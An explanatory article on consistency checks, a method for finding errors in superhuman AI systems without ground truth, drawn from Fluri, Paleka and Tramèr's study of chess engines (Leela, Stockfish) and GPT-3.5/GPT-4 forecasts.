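# Consistency checks: testing AI systems whose answers nobody can grade

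## What a consistency check is

A consistency check is a way to find errors in an AI system's answers when nobody can grade each answer. The tester asks the system several related questions and checks whether the answers fit together as the true answers must. If they do not, at least one is wrong, and the tester can know this without knowing the right answer to any of the questions. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed the method for AI models that outperform people.

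The usual way to evaluate a model is to compare its answers with an answer key, normally written by a person who knows the subject. This stops working once the model knows the subject better than that person, because when the model and the key disagree, either may be wrong. The key should contain the *ground truth*, which is the correct answer to a question, whether or not anyone knows it. A tester without the ground truth can sometimes still judge overall performance. For example, counting wins is enough to show that chess engines beat every human player, but it does not show which of their moves were mistakes, and no human plays well enough to grade those moves.

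In October 2026, OpenAI released results on open problems from a model it had not made public (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). The release contained 722 manuscripts, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), and OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error. Only about 42% of the main results have a formal proof that a computer can check step by step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). For the rest, readers depend on specialists who are able and willing to go through the argument.

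Much research on this difficulty, called *scalable oversight*, has people and capable models work together to reach answers they can rely on. Fluri and colleagues describe their work as a complement to this research. They look for confident answers that a person can show to be wrong.

### A World Cup forecast

Their opening example is a model that forecasts football. Suppose, they wrote three years before the 2026 men's World Cup, that the model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the tournament. The World Cup starts with a group stage, a set of small leagues that send their best teams on to the knockout rounds, and no team can win the cup without getting through it. Every course of events in which Argentina wins is therefore also one in which Argentina survives the group stage, and there are others in which it survives and loses later. With W for winning the cup and G for surviving the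 group stage:

Pr(G) = Pr(W) + Pr(G and not W)

The last term cannot be less than zero, so the model has to give G at least the 50% that it gave W. If it gives G 40%, the chance that Argentina gets through the group but fails to win the cup would have to be minus 10%, which is impossible. At least one of the two forecasts is therefore wrong. The check doesn't show which one, and both may be. Anyone who follows football would suspect the 50%, since teams rarely start a World Cup with an even chance of winning it, but the check does not use that knowledge.

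Argentina survived the group stage and lost the final 1-0 to Spain, according to PBS News' *PHOTOS* (2026), but the check didn't depend on that result. The forecasts of 50% and 40% were already inconsistent when the model gave them. The result also does little to show which forecast was wrong. Events with a 50% chance fail to happen half the time, so Argentina's defeat doesn't prove that 50% was too high.

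### The definition

The general form needs two relations. Let x₁, x₂, … be questions and y₁, y₂, … their ground truths. P is a relation that may hold among questions, and Q is a relation that may hold among answers. A consistency rule links them:

if P(x₁, x₂, …), then Q(y₁, y₂, …)

Nobody has the ground truths, so the tester applies the rule to the answers that the model f gives:

if P(x₁, x₂, …), then Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

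In the football example, P is "the event in x₁ cannot happen unless the event in x₂ happens", and Q is "the first probability is no higher than the second". A set of answers that breaks the rule is a *violation*. Its *violation size* is how far the answers are from obeying the rule, here 10 percentage points.

When P holds among the questions, Q holds among the ground truths. If the model answered every question correctly, each f(xᵢ) would equal yᵢ, so Q would also hold among its answers. So if Q fails among the model's answers, at least one of them is wrong.

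A consistency check depends on P and Q being relations that a person can verify. The tester has to be sure that the questions stand in relation P and that P implies Q. This is much easier than knowing the answers, since someone with no idea of Argentina's chances can still read the tournament rules.

Strictly, a model is consistent with respect to a pair P and Q only if the rule holds for all inputs. One counterexample is enough to disprove consistency, but no tester can try every input to prove it. Fluri and colleagues note that proving consistency is hard for most properties. For example, proving that a model is stable under small input changes designed to mislead it is NP-hard, which roughly means that no known method solves every case efficiently.

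For a forecast, it is more useful to treat the true answer as the probability that the available evidence supports than as the eventual outcome, yes or no. If the true answer were the outcome, a forecast of 50% would always be wrong, and finding an error in it would be trivial. Nobody knows the probability that the evidence supported for Argentina, but the probability of surviving the group stage was at least as large. Forecasts that satisfy all such constraints are *coherent*, meaning that a single probability distribution could produce them together. The 50% and the 40% are not coherent, so no evidence could have justified both.

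### Kinds of relation

Most of the checks that Fluri and colleagues use rest on one of four relations.

| Relation | P, among the questions | Q, among the true answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | x₂ asks whether the event in x₁ will fail to happen | y₁ + y₂ = 1 | Will women hold over half of the US Senate in 2035? Will they hold half or less? |
| Equivalence | x₁ and x₂ pose the same problem in different forms | y₁ = y₂ | A chess position without pawns, and the same position after a quarter turn of the board |
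| Monotonicity | x₁, x₂, … ask for one quantity at later and later dates, and it can only fall | y₁ ≥ y₂ ≥ … | The men's 100 metres world record in 2028, 2032 and 2036 |
| Ordering | x₂ describes a case that is plainly worse than x₁ | y₂ is no more favourable than y₁ | Bail for a suspect, and for the same suspect with one more crime on record |

Equivalence covers paraphrase, where the wording changes but the meaning stays the same, and symmetry, where the object changes in a way that cannot affect the correct answer. Finding a symmetry takes some knowledge of the field. For example, rotating a chess position by a quarter turn gives an equivalent position only when there are no pawns, which move in one direction, and no possibility of castling, which depends on where the king and rook started. The simplest equivalent pair is a question and an exact copy of it. Language models often generate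 text partly at random, so the same question can get two different answers. Testers have to account for this before they can study subtler inconsistencies, for example by asking each question several times and taking the median answer.

Ordering resembles monotonicity, but the cases need not fall in a single sequence as years do. Criminal records, for example, can differ in several ways. One suspect may have a felony and no earlier offences, and another a misdemeanour and six earlier offences. Reasonable people could rank either record as worse, so the check doesn't apply to that pair. It applies only when one record is worse in some respect and no better in any other. The World Cup example is also an ordering, since surviving the group stage is the easier of the two feats.

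A relation can also involve more than two answers. For two events A and B, a tester can ask for the chance of each, the chance of A if B happens and the chance of B if A happens. Bayes' rule requires that Pr(A given B) × Pr(B) = Pr(B given A) × Pr(A), so if none of the chances is zero, any three of the answers determine the fourth. A model can give four answers that each look sensible but together violate the rule.

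When the answers are numbers, requiring exact equality is usually too strict. A model that gives 70% to an event and 31% to its negation has broken the rule by one percentage point, which few people would call a failure of reasoning. Testers therefore set a tolerance and count only the violations that exceed it.

### Why consistent answers can still be wrong

Consistency is a *necessary condition* for correctness. It must hold if the answers are all correct, but it can also hold when they are wrong. The simplest case involves a statement S and its negation. Suppose S is true, although nobody knows it, and a model answers a yes-or-no question about each.

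| "Is S true?" | "Is S false?" | Check | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | passes | both |
| no | yes | passes | neither |
| yes | yes | violation | the first only |

Two answers of "no" are also a violation, and only the second answer is correct. The model can get something wrong in three ways, and the check catches two of them. It misses the case in which both answers are wrong, because the two wrong answers are consistent with each other. A person who doesn't know whether S is true can't tell the first line from the second. If S were false, the same two pairs of answers would pass, but their verdicts in the last column would be swapped.

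Adding questions can expose errors that the negation check misses. If S follows from another statement R, and the model answers that R is true and S is false, an ordering check detects the contradiction. But the model may also answer that R is false, which removes the contradiction. Any set of answers that are consistent with one another will pass every such check, even if some of them are false.

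### Hard and soft checks

A *hard check* uses a rule that always holds, so if a model's answers break it, at least one of them is wrong. For example, the number of people who have ever climbed Mount Everest cannot fall from one year to the next, so a model that forecasts a fall has made a mistake. A *soft check* uses a rule that usually holds. A growing city will normally have more people in 2040 than in 2030, but cities do shrink, so a lower forecast for 2040 is a reason to look closer but doesn't prove an error.

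In software testing, *soundness* means that every violation found is a real error, and *completeness* is the degree to which a set of checks catches the errors that exist. Fluri and colleagues mostly use hard checks, which favours soundness but finds fewer errors. This suits their purpose because false alarms are difficult to expose without an answer key, and a method that produced many of them would leave the tester with a second set of claims that nobody can grade.

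How strict a check is can depend on one word. Fluri and colleagues include a pair of questions about Cavendish bananas, the standard supermarket variety, among their examples of paraphrase. One asks whether the Cavendish share of world banana exports will fall below half "by 2035", the other whether this will happen "before 2035". A reader who takes "by 2035" to include that year sees two different questions, and a careful forecaster could give them slightly different answers. The sprint record is not a perfect example either, since athletics authorities sometimes annul a mark after a doping case and the official record time then goes back up. Fluri and colleagues used a language model to write many of their paraphrases and reviewed the results by hand, but they acknowledge that they may have missed some unsound pairs.

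A tester can argue for soundness from the rule alone. Completeness is harder to measure because it requires a count of all the errors, which nobody has without ground truth. Fluri and colleagues expect the balance between the two to shift as models improve. Once violations of hard rules become rare, testers may have to accept softer rules to find any errors, and then have people, or models they trust, separate the real errors from the false alarms.

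### Where the idea comes from

Software testers met the same problem long before AI researchers did, in programs whose correct output nobody can work out by other means. Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen and colleagues introduced in 1998, avoids the problem by checking whether a known relation holds across several runs of a program. A tester who cannot calculate a sine can still run a sine program on an angle and on 180 degrees minus that angle, and the two outputs must match. In 2022 Maria Christakis and colleagues tested machine-learning models for *k-safety* properties, which show up only when one compares k runs. Monotonicity is one such property. Their experiments included one on legal decisions, with small neural networks and decision trees. Fluri and colleagues present their method as an instance of metamorphic testing, but they aimed at answers that are "explicitly beyond human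 knowledge", whereas earlier work mostly dealt with answers that were difficult to obtain.

In 2023 few tasks outside games fitted that description. Chess did, because engines had long been better than human players. The other experiments were in forecasting and law, which lack an answer key for different reasons. Forecasts are about events that haven't happened yet. In law, people disagree about the right decision, and some outcomes never become known. If a judge keeps a suspect in jail, nobody will learn whether that person would have committed another crime if released.

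## Chess engines that value the same position differently

Fluri and colleagues tested whether Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, gives equal scores to two positions that are equivalent under the rules of chess. It usually does, but in a small share of cases the two scores are far apart.

### How Leela scores a position

Leela combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network estimates how the game will end and assigns each move a probability that reflects how promising it looks. The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible continuations. It follows promising moves from the current position until it reaches one it has not yet examined, which the network then evaluates. The search uses the result to update the scores of all the moves that led there, then starts again from the current position. The move probabilities narrow the search to the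 more likely moves, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*.

Each step of this kind adds one *node* to the tree. With a single node, the engine does no search, and the score is the network's initial evaluation of the position. More nodes take more time and make the engine stronger.

The score, q, runs from -1 to 1. A score of 1 means a certain win for the player to move, 0 a draw and -1 a certain loss. Leela scores every move it considers and gives the position the score of the best one. Behind the single number are three probabilities, for a win, a draw and a loss, as Mathiot, Goudet and Cazenave, in *Optimized Kernels in MobileNet Architectures for Computer Chess*, explain. The score is the difference between two of them:

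q = Pr(win) - Pr(loss)

The three probabilities add up to 1, so anyone who knows q and the chance of a draw can work out the chance of a win:

Pr(win) = (q + 1 - Pr(draw)) / 2

For example, a player with a 45% chance of winning, a 40% chance of drawing and a 15% chance of losing has a score of 0.30.

Chess has no dice or hidden cards, so every position has a fixed result if both sides play perfectly. That result is the ground truth and can only be -1, 0 or 1, but for most middle-game positions nobody knows which. Leela reports an expected result instead. As with the World Cup forecast, the useful comparison is with the best estimate that the evidence supports. In chess, the evidence is the position and whatever the search has found about it. Equivalent positions provide the same evidence, so they should get the same score, whoever would win with perfect play.

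### Four rules that an amateur can verify

Sometimes a player has only one legal move, for example when the king is in check and has a single square to go to. That move cannot change the result, so the positions before and after it should be equally good for that player. Leela always scores from the point of view of the player to move, so the second score should be the negative of the first. If White has 0.3 before the forced move, Black should have -0.3 after it.

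The *recommended-move* check extends this to positions where the player has a choice. The tester plays Leela's recommended move and gets a new score. Leela's original score was its estimate for that move, so both scores describe the position after the move. If Leela recommends a bad move and scores it highly, the second score may reveal the mistake.

This rule needs some tolerance, because an expected score has to become an actual result by the end of the game. If White has a score of 0.4 and wins 60 moves later, counting both players' moves, the score has to rise by 0.6, an average of 0.01 per move. With N moves to go, the average drift is of the order of 1/N. The second search also starts one move later, so it can reach slightly further ahead with the same number of nodes. A change of 0.01 or 0.02 is therefore not a sign of a fault, but neither effect would normally explain a change of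 0.5 after a single move that the engine itself recommended.

The check on *board transformations* uses the symmetry of positions without pawns or castling. Rotating such a position by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, or reflecting it across any of four lines, doesn't change the result under perfect play.

The players can be swapped in any position. White and Black exchange set-ups and the turn passes to the other colour, so the player to move faces the same problem with pieces of the other colour. Fluri and colleagues call this check *position mirroring*.

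All four checks compare an engine's scores rather than its chosen moves, because a tiny change in score can make it switch between two equally good moves.

### Results at 400 nodes

For three of the checks, Fluri and colleagues took 400,000 positions from Caissabase, a database of master-level games. They chose middle-game positions, after move 15 and with at least ten pieces on the board, because openings and endgames are already heavily studied and partly solved. Positions with many pieces but no pawns are rare in master games, so they generated 200,000 artificial ones for the board transformations. Each has eight pieces, the same four for each player. They scored each artificial board and its seven transformed versions, and recorded the largest difference.

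Leela used 400 nodes per position. The testers switched off most of the features that make its answers vary from run to run, which slows the engine down but doesn't make it weaker. The first version of the paper gives these failure rates, by size of the difference in score:

| Check | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.1 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformation | 200,000 | 19.1% | 6.2% | 0.6% | 0.08% | 0.02% |
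| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.7% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.02% | under 0.01% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 7.1% | 0.2% | 0.02% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Player swap | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

A later version of the paper has nearly the same rates for recommended moves.

Most of the differences are small. A difference of 0.05 corresponds to moving 2.5 percentage points of probability from winning to losing, which would rarely matter in a game. A difference of 0.5 corresponds to moving 25 points, and at least one of the two scores must then be off by 0.25 or more. About 160 of the 200,000 artificial boards had a difference larger than 0.5.

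The failure rates for board transformations are hard to compare with the others. Each artificial board has seven chances to fail, because the testers kept the largest of seven differences, whereas the other checks compare a single pair. Leela also learns by playing against itself, and games seldom produce boards like these, with eight pieces scattered at random and no pawns. The failures are still errors, but they are weak evidence of how often Leela misjudges positions in a normal game.

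In one of the worst cases, rotating the board changed the engine's estimate of White's chance of winning from 1% to 71%. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended Re8, which moves a rook to the square e8. After the testers played Re8, Leela's estimate for Black fell to 0%, because the move gives White an opportunity for checkmate. A person who would never have found the mate can follow it once the engine points it out, and so can confirm that the 68% was wrong. Playing the recommended move would have lost Black the game.

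This fits a known weakness of Leela Chess Zero, which, according to the project's own wiki, misses tactics that are relatively shallow for an engine of its strength. One likely reason is the way it divides its search. Before Black plays Re8, the 400 nodes have to cover Black's candidate moves and White's replies to each, and a reply to which the network assigns a low probability may get almost none of them. After Re8, the whole search goes into White's replies.

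### More search makes Leela more consistent

If shallow search causes many of the failures, a longer search should remove them. Fluri and colleagues repeated the recommended-move check on human games, varying the search length from 1 to 3,200 nodes.

| Nodes | Over 0.05 | Over 0.1 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 32.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
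| 200 | 26.8% | 4.7% | 0.3% | 0.04% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 800 | 12.8% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 1,600 | 10.5% | 1.0% | 0.06% | under 0.01% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |

Without search, the network is very inconsistent, and more than one recommended move in ten changes the score by over 0.25. Searching 100 nodes cuts that rate to about a twentieth of its original value, but progress is slower after that. Increasing the search eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 nodes, cuts failures over 0.05 only to a third of their earlier rate and failures over 0.25 to between a sixth and a seventh.

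At higher node counts, the logarithm of the failure rate falls almost linearly as the logarithm of the node count rises, so each doubling of the search removes about the same fraction of the remaining failures. Between 400 and 3,200 nodes, a doubling removes on average about 30% of the failures over 0.05 and nearly half of those over 0.25. Large failures therefore disappear faster than small ones, but if this pattern continues, no amount of search will bring either rate to zero. The testers recorded no difference above 0.75 at 1,600 or 3,200 nodes, though this doesn't prove that no such position exists.

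Part of the improvement may come from better moves rather than better scores. With more search, Leela may recommend a different move, so the check may test different moves at different node counts. A stronger engine recommends fewer blunders like Re8, and that alone lowers the failure rate.

### Breeding positions that fail

Random sampling finds errors more slowly as they get rarer. Fluri and colleagues therefore tried an *adversarial search*, which uses optimisation to look for inputs on which a model fails. They used a genetic algorithm, which imitates breeding and selection, to find pawnless boards that Leela scores very differently when they are rotated 180 degrees.

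The algorithm starts with 1,000 random boards and measures the difference in score between each board and its rotated copy. It selects boards with large differences as parents, pairs them at random and exchanges some of their pieces. Then it makes a small random change to each new board, such as moving a piece to an empty square, changing whose turn it is, or replacing a piece type for both players. The new boards become the next generation. After 20 generations, or sooner if a stopping rule applies, the algorithm restarts with new random boards, and it stops once it has examined 50,000 boards in total. Random search also examined 50,000 boards.

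The procedure is *black-box*, meaning that it needs access only to the engine's answers and not to its internal workings.

The two versions of the paper make different claims about how well this works. The first reports up to 40 times as many failures as random search, the later one up to 9 times. The two figures count different things:

| Experiment | Over 0.5, random | Over 0.5, genetic | Over 0.75, random | Over 0.75, genetic |
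|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 0.01% | 0.4% | under 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Later version, run 1 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| Later version, run 2 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Later version, run 3 | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.01% | 0.08% |

The ratio of 40 is genetic search's failure rate (0.4%) divided by random search's (0.01%), counting differences over 0.5. The ratio of 9 is 0.09% divided by 0.01%, counting differences over 0.75 in the first of three runs. At the 0.5 threshold, the later experiments give ratios of 4, 10 and 6. Genetic search found failures over 0.5 at a similar rate in both versions, so the ratio fell mainly because random search found them five times as often in the later one.

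Such ratios are also imprecise because their denominators are very small. A rate of 0.01% among 50,000 boards is about five boards, but because the rate is rounded, the actual count could be anything from three to seven. The first version's ratio would have been well over 40 with three boards in the denominator and under 30 with seven. The genetic search clearly finds more large failures, but the data don't allow an estimate more precise than "several times as many".

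The later version shows the reverse for small failures, with random search finding a difference over 0.05 on 15.0% of boards and the genetic search on only 8.5 to 8.9%. The failure rate in an adversarial search also doesn't measure how often an engine fails in ordinary use, because the algorithm selects for boards that cause failures. Boards descended from the same parents tend to resemble each other, so 100 failures from a genetic search may come from far fewer than 100 different weaknesses.

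### Stockfish with and without a neural network

Fluri and colleagues also tested Stockfish 15.1 to see whether the checks work on an engine of a different design. Stockfish examines far more positions than Leela and uses much less computation on each. Its search, principal variation search, skips lines of play that it can determine will not affect the choice of move. Its network is small enough for the engine to explore about 50 million positions per second, according to cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021). The tested release could also score positions without the network, using a formula written by human experts.

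To compare the engines fairly at equal strength, the testers let each version of Stockfish play at least 1,000 games against Leela at 400 nodes, and adjusted Stockfish's search until the match was roughly even. The neural version needed about 81,000 nodes. For the hand-written version, the paper's appendix gives 4,100,000 nodes in the description of the set-up but "1400k", or 1.4 million, in a remark on the results. The larger figure is almost certainly right, and "1400k" looks like a typo for 4100k. The testers repeat the larger figure in the set-up section when explaining why they halved the number of positions for this version, and they also gave four million in an online discussion.

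At equal strength, the hand-written version turned out to be more consistent than the neural one. This could mean that the hand-written formula handles equivalent positions better, or that a search fifty times as large corrects more of its errors. To separate the two explanations, the testers ran the hand-written version again with only 81,000 nodes. These are the shares of positions with a difference over 0.25:

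| Check | Neural, 81,000 nodes | Hand-written, 4.1 million nodes | Hand-written, 81,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended move | 5.1% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Player swap | 4.7% | 1.4% | 4.5% |
| Forced move | 2.8% | 1.7% | 5.6% |
| Board transformation | 3.6% | 1.2% | 12.4% |

With the smaller search, the hand-written version loses its advantage. It does about as well as the neural version on recommended moves and player swaps, and much worse on the other two checks. Fluri and colleagues call this slight evidence that the amount of search matters more for consistency than a well-trained evaluation. The clearest support comes from board transformations, where cutting the search raised the failure rate tenfold. But on the same check, the neural version fails less than a third as often as the hand-written one with equal search, so evaluation quality matters too.

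The experiment also shows that a stronger engine is not always more consistent. At 81,000 nodes each, the neural version would win a large majority of games against the hand-written one, but it is no more consistent on two of the four checks.

Stockfish's neural version has differences over 0.25 on 5.1% of recommended moves, compared with 0.2% for Leela. These rates don't establish that Stockfish is less consistent, because the two engines' figures are not on the same scale, even though both run from -1 to 1. Stockfish measures advantage in *centipawns*, hundredths of a pawn's value. The testers couldn't use these directly because the same difference in centipawns can mean different things. A change from 200 to -200 turns a likely win into a likely loss, while a change from 600 to 200, also a difference of 400, still leaves a likely win. So they used Stockfish's own formula to turn centipawns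 into chances of a win, a draw and a loss, and calculated q from those.

Stockfish's formula gives a score of 1 or -1 whenever a win or loss seems likely enough, whereas Leela gives those scores only when it has found a forced checkmate. Stockfish's scores are therefore closer to the ends of the scale, which makes the differences between them larger. For this reason, Fluri and colleagues warn against comparing Stockfish's differences with Leela's. They add that the many extreme failures are evidence that Stockfish's formula is poorly calibrated, meaning that the chances it gives don't match how often the engine wins.

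### A check that Leela may pass by design

Leela does far better on the player swap than on any other check. Its evaluations differ by more than 0.05 in only 0.4% of positions, compared with 7.1% for forced moves. The swap is not easy for every engine, since the neural version of Stockfish fails it almost as often as the recommended-move check. The way Leela's network receives a position is a simpler explanation for its good result than the network having learned that colour makes no difference.

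The input consists of 112 grids of eight by eight numbers, according to the Leela Chess Zero documentation. Mathiot and colleagues explain that in the classic format, the first six grids show the pieces of the player to move, one grid for each type of piece, and the next six show the opponent's. There are no grids for White and Black as such. More grids hold earlier positions, castling rights and other details. According to an answer in the project's forum thread *Input planes for neural network* (2020), the networks always train from White's perspective and "things are switched" when Black is to move.

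The code of lczerolens, a software library that reproduces this format, turns the board upside down when Black is to move, so that the player to move always starts from the same side. A position and its swapped version therefore fill every grid with the same numbers, except the one that marks whether Black is to move, provided that the castling rights and earlier positions change sides with the pieces.

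Without that grid, both positions would give the network exactly the same input. The output and the search would then be the same too, so the check could fail only because of small irregularities in the hardware. A pass would confirm that the programmers had written the conversion correctly, but it would not measure how well the engine judges chess positions. The extra grid makes the check test slightly more, because the network's output could now change in response to a marker that should make no difference. The few failures suggest that it sometimes does.

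This reading assumes that the tested network used Leela's classic input format or something close to it. Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) announced another format that allows "board flips and rotations". According to release notes quoted in the forum thread *Lc0 soon to support chess960*, this format was meant to stop "trivially equivalent" positions from reaching the network as different inputs. A network that receives every rotated board in one standard orientation should also pass the rotation check automatically. The tested network's evaluation changed from 1% to 71% after a rotation, so it probably did not use that format.

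Building a symmetry into the input is good engineering because it removes a whole class of errors. Other programmers do it too: *Devlog of Leorik*, the development diary of another engine, includes a discussion of a network that mirrors the board so that the king is always on the left. But this doesn't improve the engine's other judgments. If Leela undervalues a certain kind of attack, it will do so equally for White and Black, and the player swap will never reveal the error. The forced-move and recommended-move checks are more informative here, because the positions before and after a move give the network different inputs, and the input format doesn't force their scores to agree.

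### Whether the tested engine was superhuman

A chess player who read the paper objected in an online discussion that nobody had shown Leela to be superhuman at the node counts used in the experiments. Leela earned its reputation in computer tournaments, where it searches far more than 400 or even 1,600 positions per move. At those lower counts, the critic argued, it might play anywhere from strong amateur to grandmaster level. The critic ran a similar version of Leela on one pair of mirrored positions from the paper. With about 12,000 nodes, which took a few seconds on an ordinary graphics card, it found a clearly winning move in both positions.

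The team replied with estimates of Leela's playing strength. A 2021 test rated a version of Leela at roughly 3,000 with 100 nodes and 3,300 with 1,000 nodes. The highest human rating is 2,882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 3,000 would score about 66% against Carlsen at his peak, and one rated 3,300 about 92%. Contributors to Leela also told the team that newer versions were probably superhuman with as few as 20 nodes. These figures are rough, since engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines and those ratings are only loosely comparable to human ones. But Leela's lead over the best human at 400 nodes is large enough to allow for a considerable error.

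After a private exchange with one of the researchers, the critic withdrew most of the objection, accepting that Leela is "almost certainly superhuman" with hundreds of nodes and up to 1,600, but still doubted that it is superhuman with a single node. The team had pointed to a program on the chess site Lichess that plays Leela's moves without search and ranks among the top 0.1% of players there. That is very strong but not beyond the best humans, so it doesn't contradict the critic's remaining doubt. The single-node failure rates are therefore those of a strong human-level player, and the rates from 100 nodes upwards are those of a superhuman one.

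Even if the critic had been right, every large difference between equivalent positions would still be an error. The dispute was over whether a superhuman player makes such errors. The experiment with 12,000 nodes doesn't settle that, because a mistake that disappears with a longer search is still a mistake at 400 nodes, where Leela already outplays people. The experiment also used a different version of the engine, and the team noted that failures on particular positions don't necessarily carry over between versions.

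The critic's test does show a practical advantage of chess. When two scores conflict, the tester can let the engine search longer and often find out which was wrong. The longer search is an imperfect answer key, but it takes only a few seconds of computing.

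## GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as forecasters

A tester has to wait until 2035 to grade a forecast for 2035, because forecasting has no equivalent of letting a chess engine search longer. Fluri and colleagues put questions about future events to the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, which they thought were probably worse forecasters than people. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down the tested version of GPT-3.5-turbo in September 2024 and that of GPT-4 in March 2026, so outsiders can no longer rerun the experiment in the ordinary way.

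### The questions and the prompts

The benchmark has 380 questions in 1,220 variants: 175 questions with their negations, 104 questions in four different wordings, 50 questions about a quantity in five different years, and 51 sets of four questions about a pair of events.

The first two groups come from Autocast, an existing collection of forecasting questions. For the negation pairs, the testers left out questions that would resolve before 2025, in case the models had seen the answers in their training data. GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases and helped write the other two groups. A model may do better on questions that resemble its own writing, so Fluri and colleagues regard GPT-4's results as optimistic.

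The model gave one forecast per prompt, so it could not adjust its answer to fit the other variants. Each prompt included one worked example. For probabilities, the example estimated the probability that China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak before 2030, giving reasons for and against before ending with an answer of 0.9. For quantities, it estimated how many people would have climbed all fourteen of the world's 8,000-metre peaks by 2030. The model had to follow the example by writing out its reasoning, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting, and then giving a single number on the last line.

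The testers ran everything at two settings of *temperature*, which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. At temperature 0 the model nearly always picks the most probable word, but OpenAI's models still varied a little from run to run. The testers asked each question three times at temperature 0 and six times at temperature 0.5, and took the median as the model's answer. They discarded replies that contained no valid number.

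### Four ways to measure a violation

Each check has its own formula for measuring the size of a violation on a scale from 0 to 1. Fluri and colleagues call a violation *strong* if its size is above 0.2.

**Negation.** One pair asks whether any person who has spent more than a year in cryopreservation, that is, frozen after death, will be revived or emulated before 2200, and whether no such person will be. The violation size is the distance between the sum of the two probabilities and 1:

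|Pr(A) + Pr(not A) - 1|

**Paraphrase.** In one set, four differently worded questions ask whether armed conflict between the United States and China will cause at least 100 deaths before 2050. The violation size is the highest answer minus the lowest, so answers of 20%, 25%, 25% and 45% give 0.25. The four questions are not exact paraphrases, because one uses "casualties" instead of "deaths", and casualties can include the wounded.

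**Monotonicity.** One set asks for the men's 100 metres world record in 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. Other sets ask how many people will have accomplished some feat, or how often some event will have occurred, such as the approval of a new medicine in the United States. The formula uses Spearman's rank correlation ρ, which compares the order of the five forecasts with the order they should have. It is 1 if the order is right and -1 if it is fully reversed. The violation size is:

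(1 - ρ) / 2

For five forecasts without ties, you can work this out by hand by squaring the number of places each forecast is out of order, adding up the squares and dividing by 40.

**Bayes' rule.** One set concerns the US election of 2024. Event A is that the Republican Party wins the presidency, and B is that it wins the popular vote. The model gives the four chances that Bayes' rule connects, and the violation size is the square root of the gap between the two products that should be equal:

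√|Pr(A) × Pr(B given A) - Pr(B) × Pr(A given B)|

The testers looked for pairs of events that were statistically dependent but had no obvious causal link, so that the conditional questions would be natural to ask.

The table gives the share of strong violations, with the mean violation size in brackets.

| Check | GPT-3.5, temperature 0 | GPT-4, temperature 0 | GPT-3.5, temperature 0.5 | GPT-4, temperature 0.5 |
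|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% (0.34) | 10.9% (0.10) | 58.9% (0.31) | 8.6% (0.10) |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% (0.21) | 12.5% (0.13) | 22.1% (0.16) | 14.4% (0.13) |
| Monotonicity | 42.0% (0.23) | 16.0% (0.11) | 26.0% (0.14) | 12.0% (0.11) |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% (0.28) | 58.8% (0.25) | 64.7% (0.24) | 74.5% (0.23) |

GPT-4 was more consistent than GPT-3.5 on the first three checks at both temperatures. The difference was largest for negation, where GPT-3.5 had 92 strong violations among 175 pairs at temperature 0 and GPT-4 had 19. The two models were close on Bayes' rule, and GPT-4 had more strong violations than GPT-3.5 at temperature 0.5.

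### Misreading the word "not"

GPT-3.5 had many negation violations close to the maximum of 1, and GPT-4 had almost none. Fluri and colleagues read GPT-3.5's replies and found that many of these violations came from confusing an event with its opposite. Sometimes the model overlooked the word "not" or otherwise misread which event the question was about. Sometimes it understood the question and reasoned correctly, but then gave the probability of the original event as its final answer.

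In all these cases the model in effect answers the same question twice. If it gives probability p both times, the answers add up to 2p and the violation size is |2p - 1|. This is 0.9 when p is 5%, but zero when p is 50%, where the check misses the mistake. The violation counts as strong only if p is below 40% or above 60%.

These violations are real errors, but they are evidence of poor reading more than of a confused view of the future. GPT-4 handled negation correctly on this benchmark, so part of its large improvement over GPT-3.5 comes from better reading. The testers don't report how many questions were misread, so we don't know how large that part is.

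### How much is due to chance

Fluri and colleagues tested how many violations come from chance by repeating the paraphrase experiment with GPT-3.5, using the same wording four times instead of four different wordings. At temperature 0, about 6% of the sets had a strong violation, compared with about 30% for paraphrases. They conclude that chance accounts for less than 20% of the strong violations.

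That is good evidence for GPT-3.5 on paraphrases, but the testers did not run the control on GPT-4. GPT-4 had strong violations on only 12.5% of paraphrase sets, so if its answers varied as much as GPT-3.5's, chance could explain about half of these violations, though GPT-4 may be steadier. They ran no such control for Bayes' rule either, where small variations in four answers can combine.

For monotonicity, the testers asked GPT-4 each question six times and looked at how much its answers spread. In some series, the answers for each year varied so widely that one could pick a value from every year and get a correct sequence. Fluri and colleagues reply that being able to do this is a very weak standard, because a consistent model's ranges should themselves move in the right direction. Suppose a model puts the 100 metres record between 9.50 and 9.55 seconds in 2025 and between 9.45 and 9.58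 in 2030. One can choose a falling pair of values from these ranges, but the upper limit has risen even though the record can only fall. At least one of GPT-4's series failed even the weak standard.

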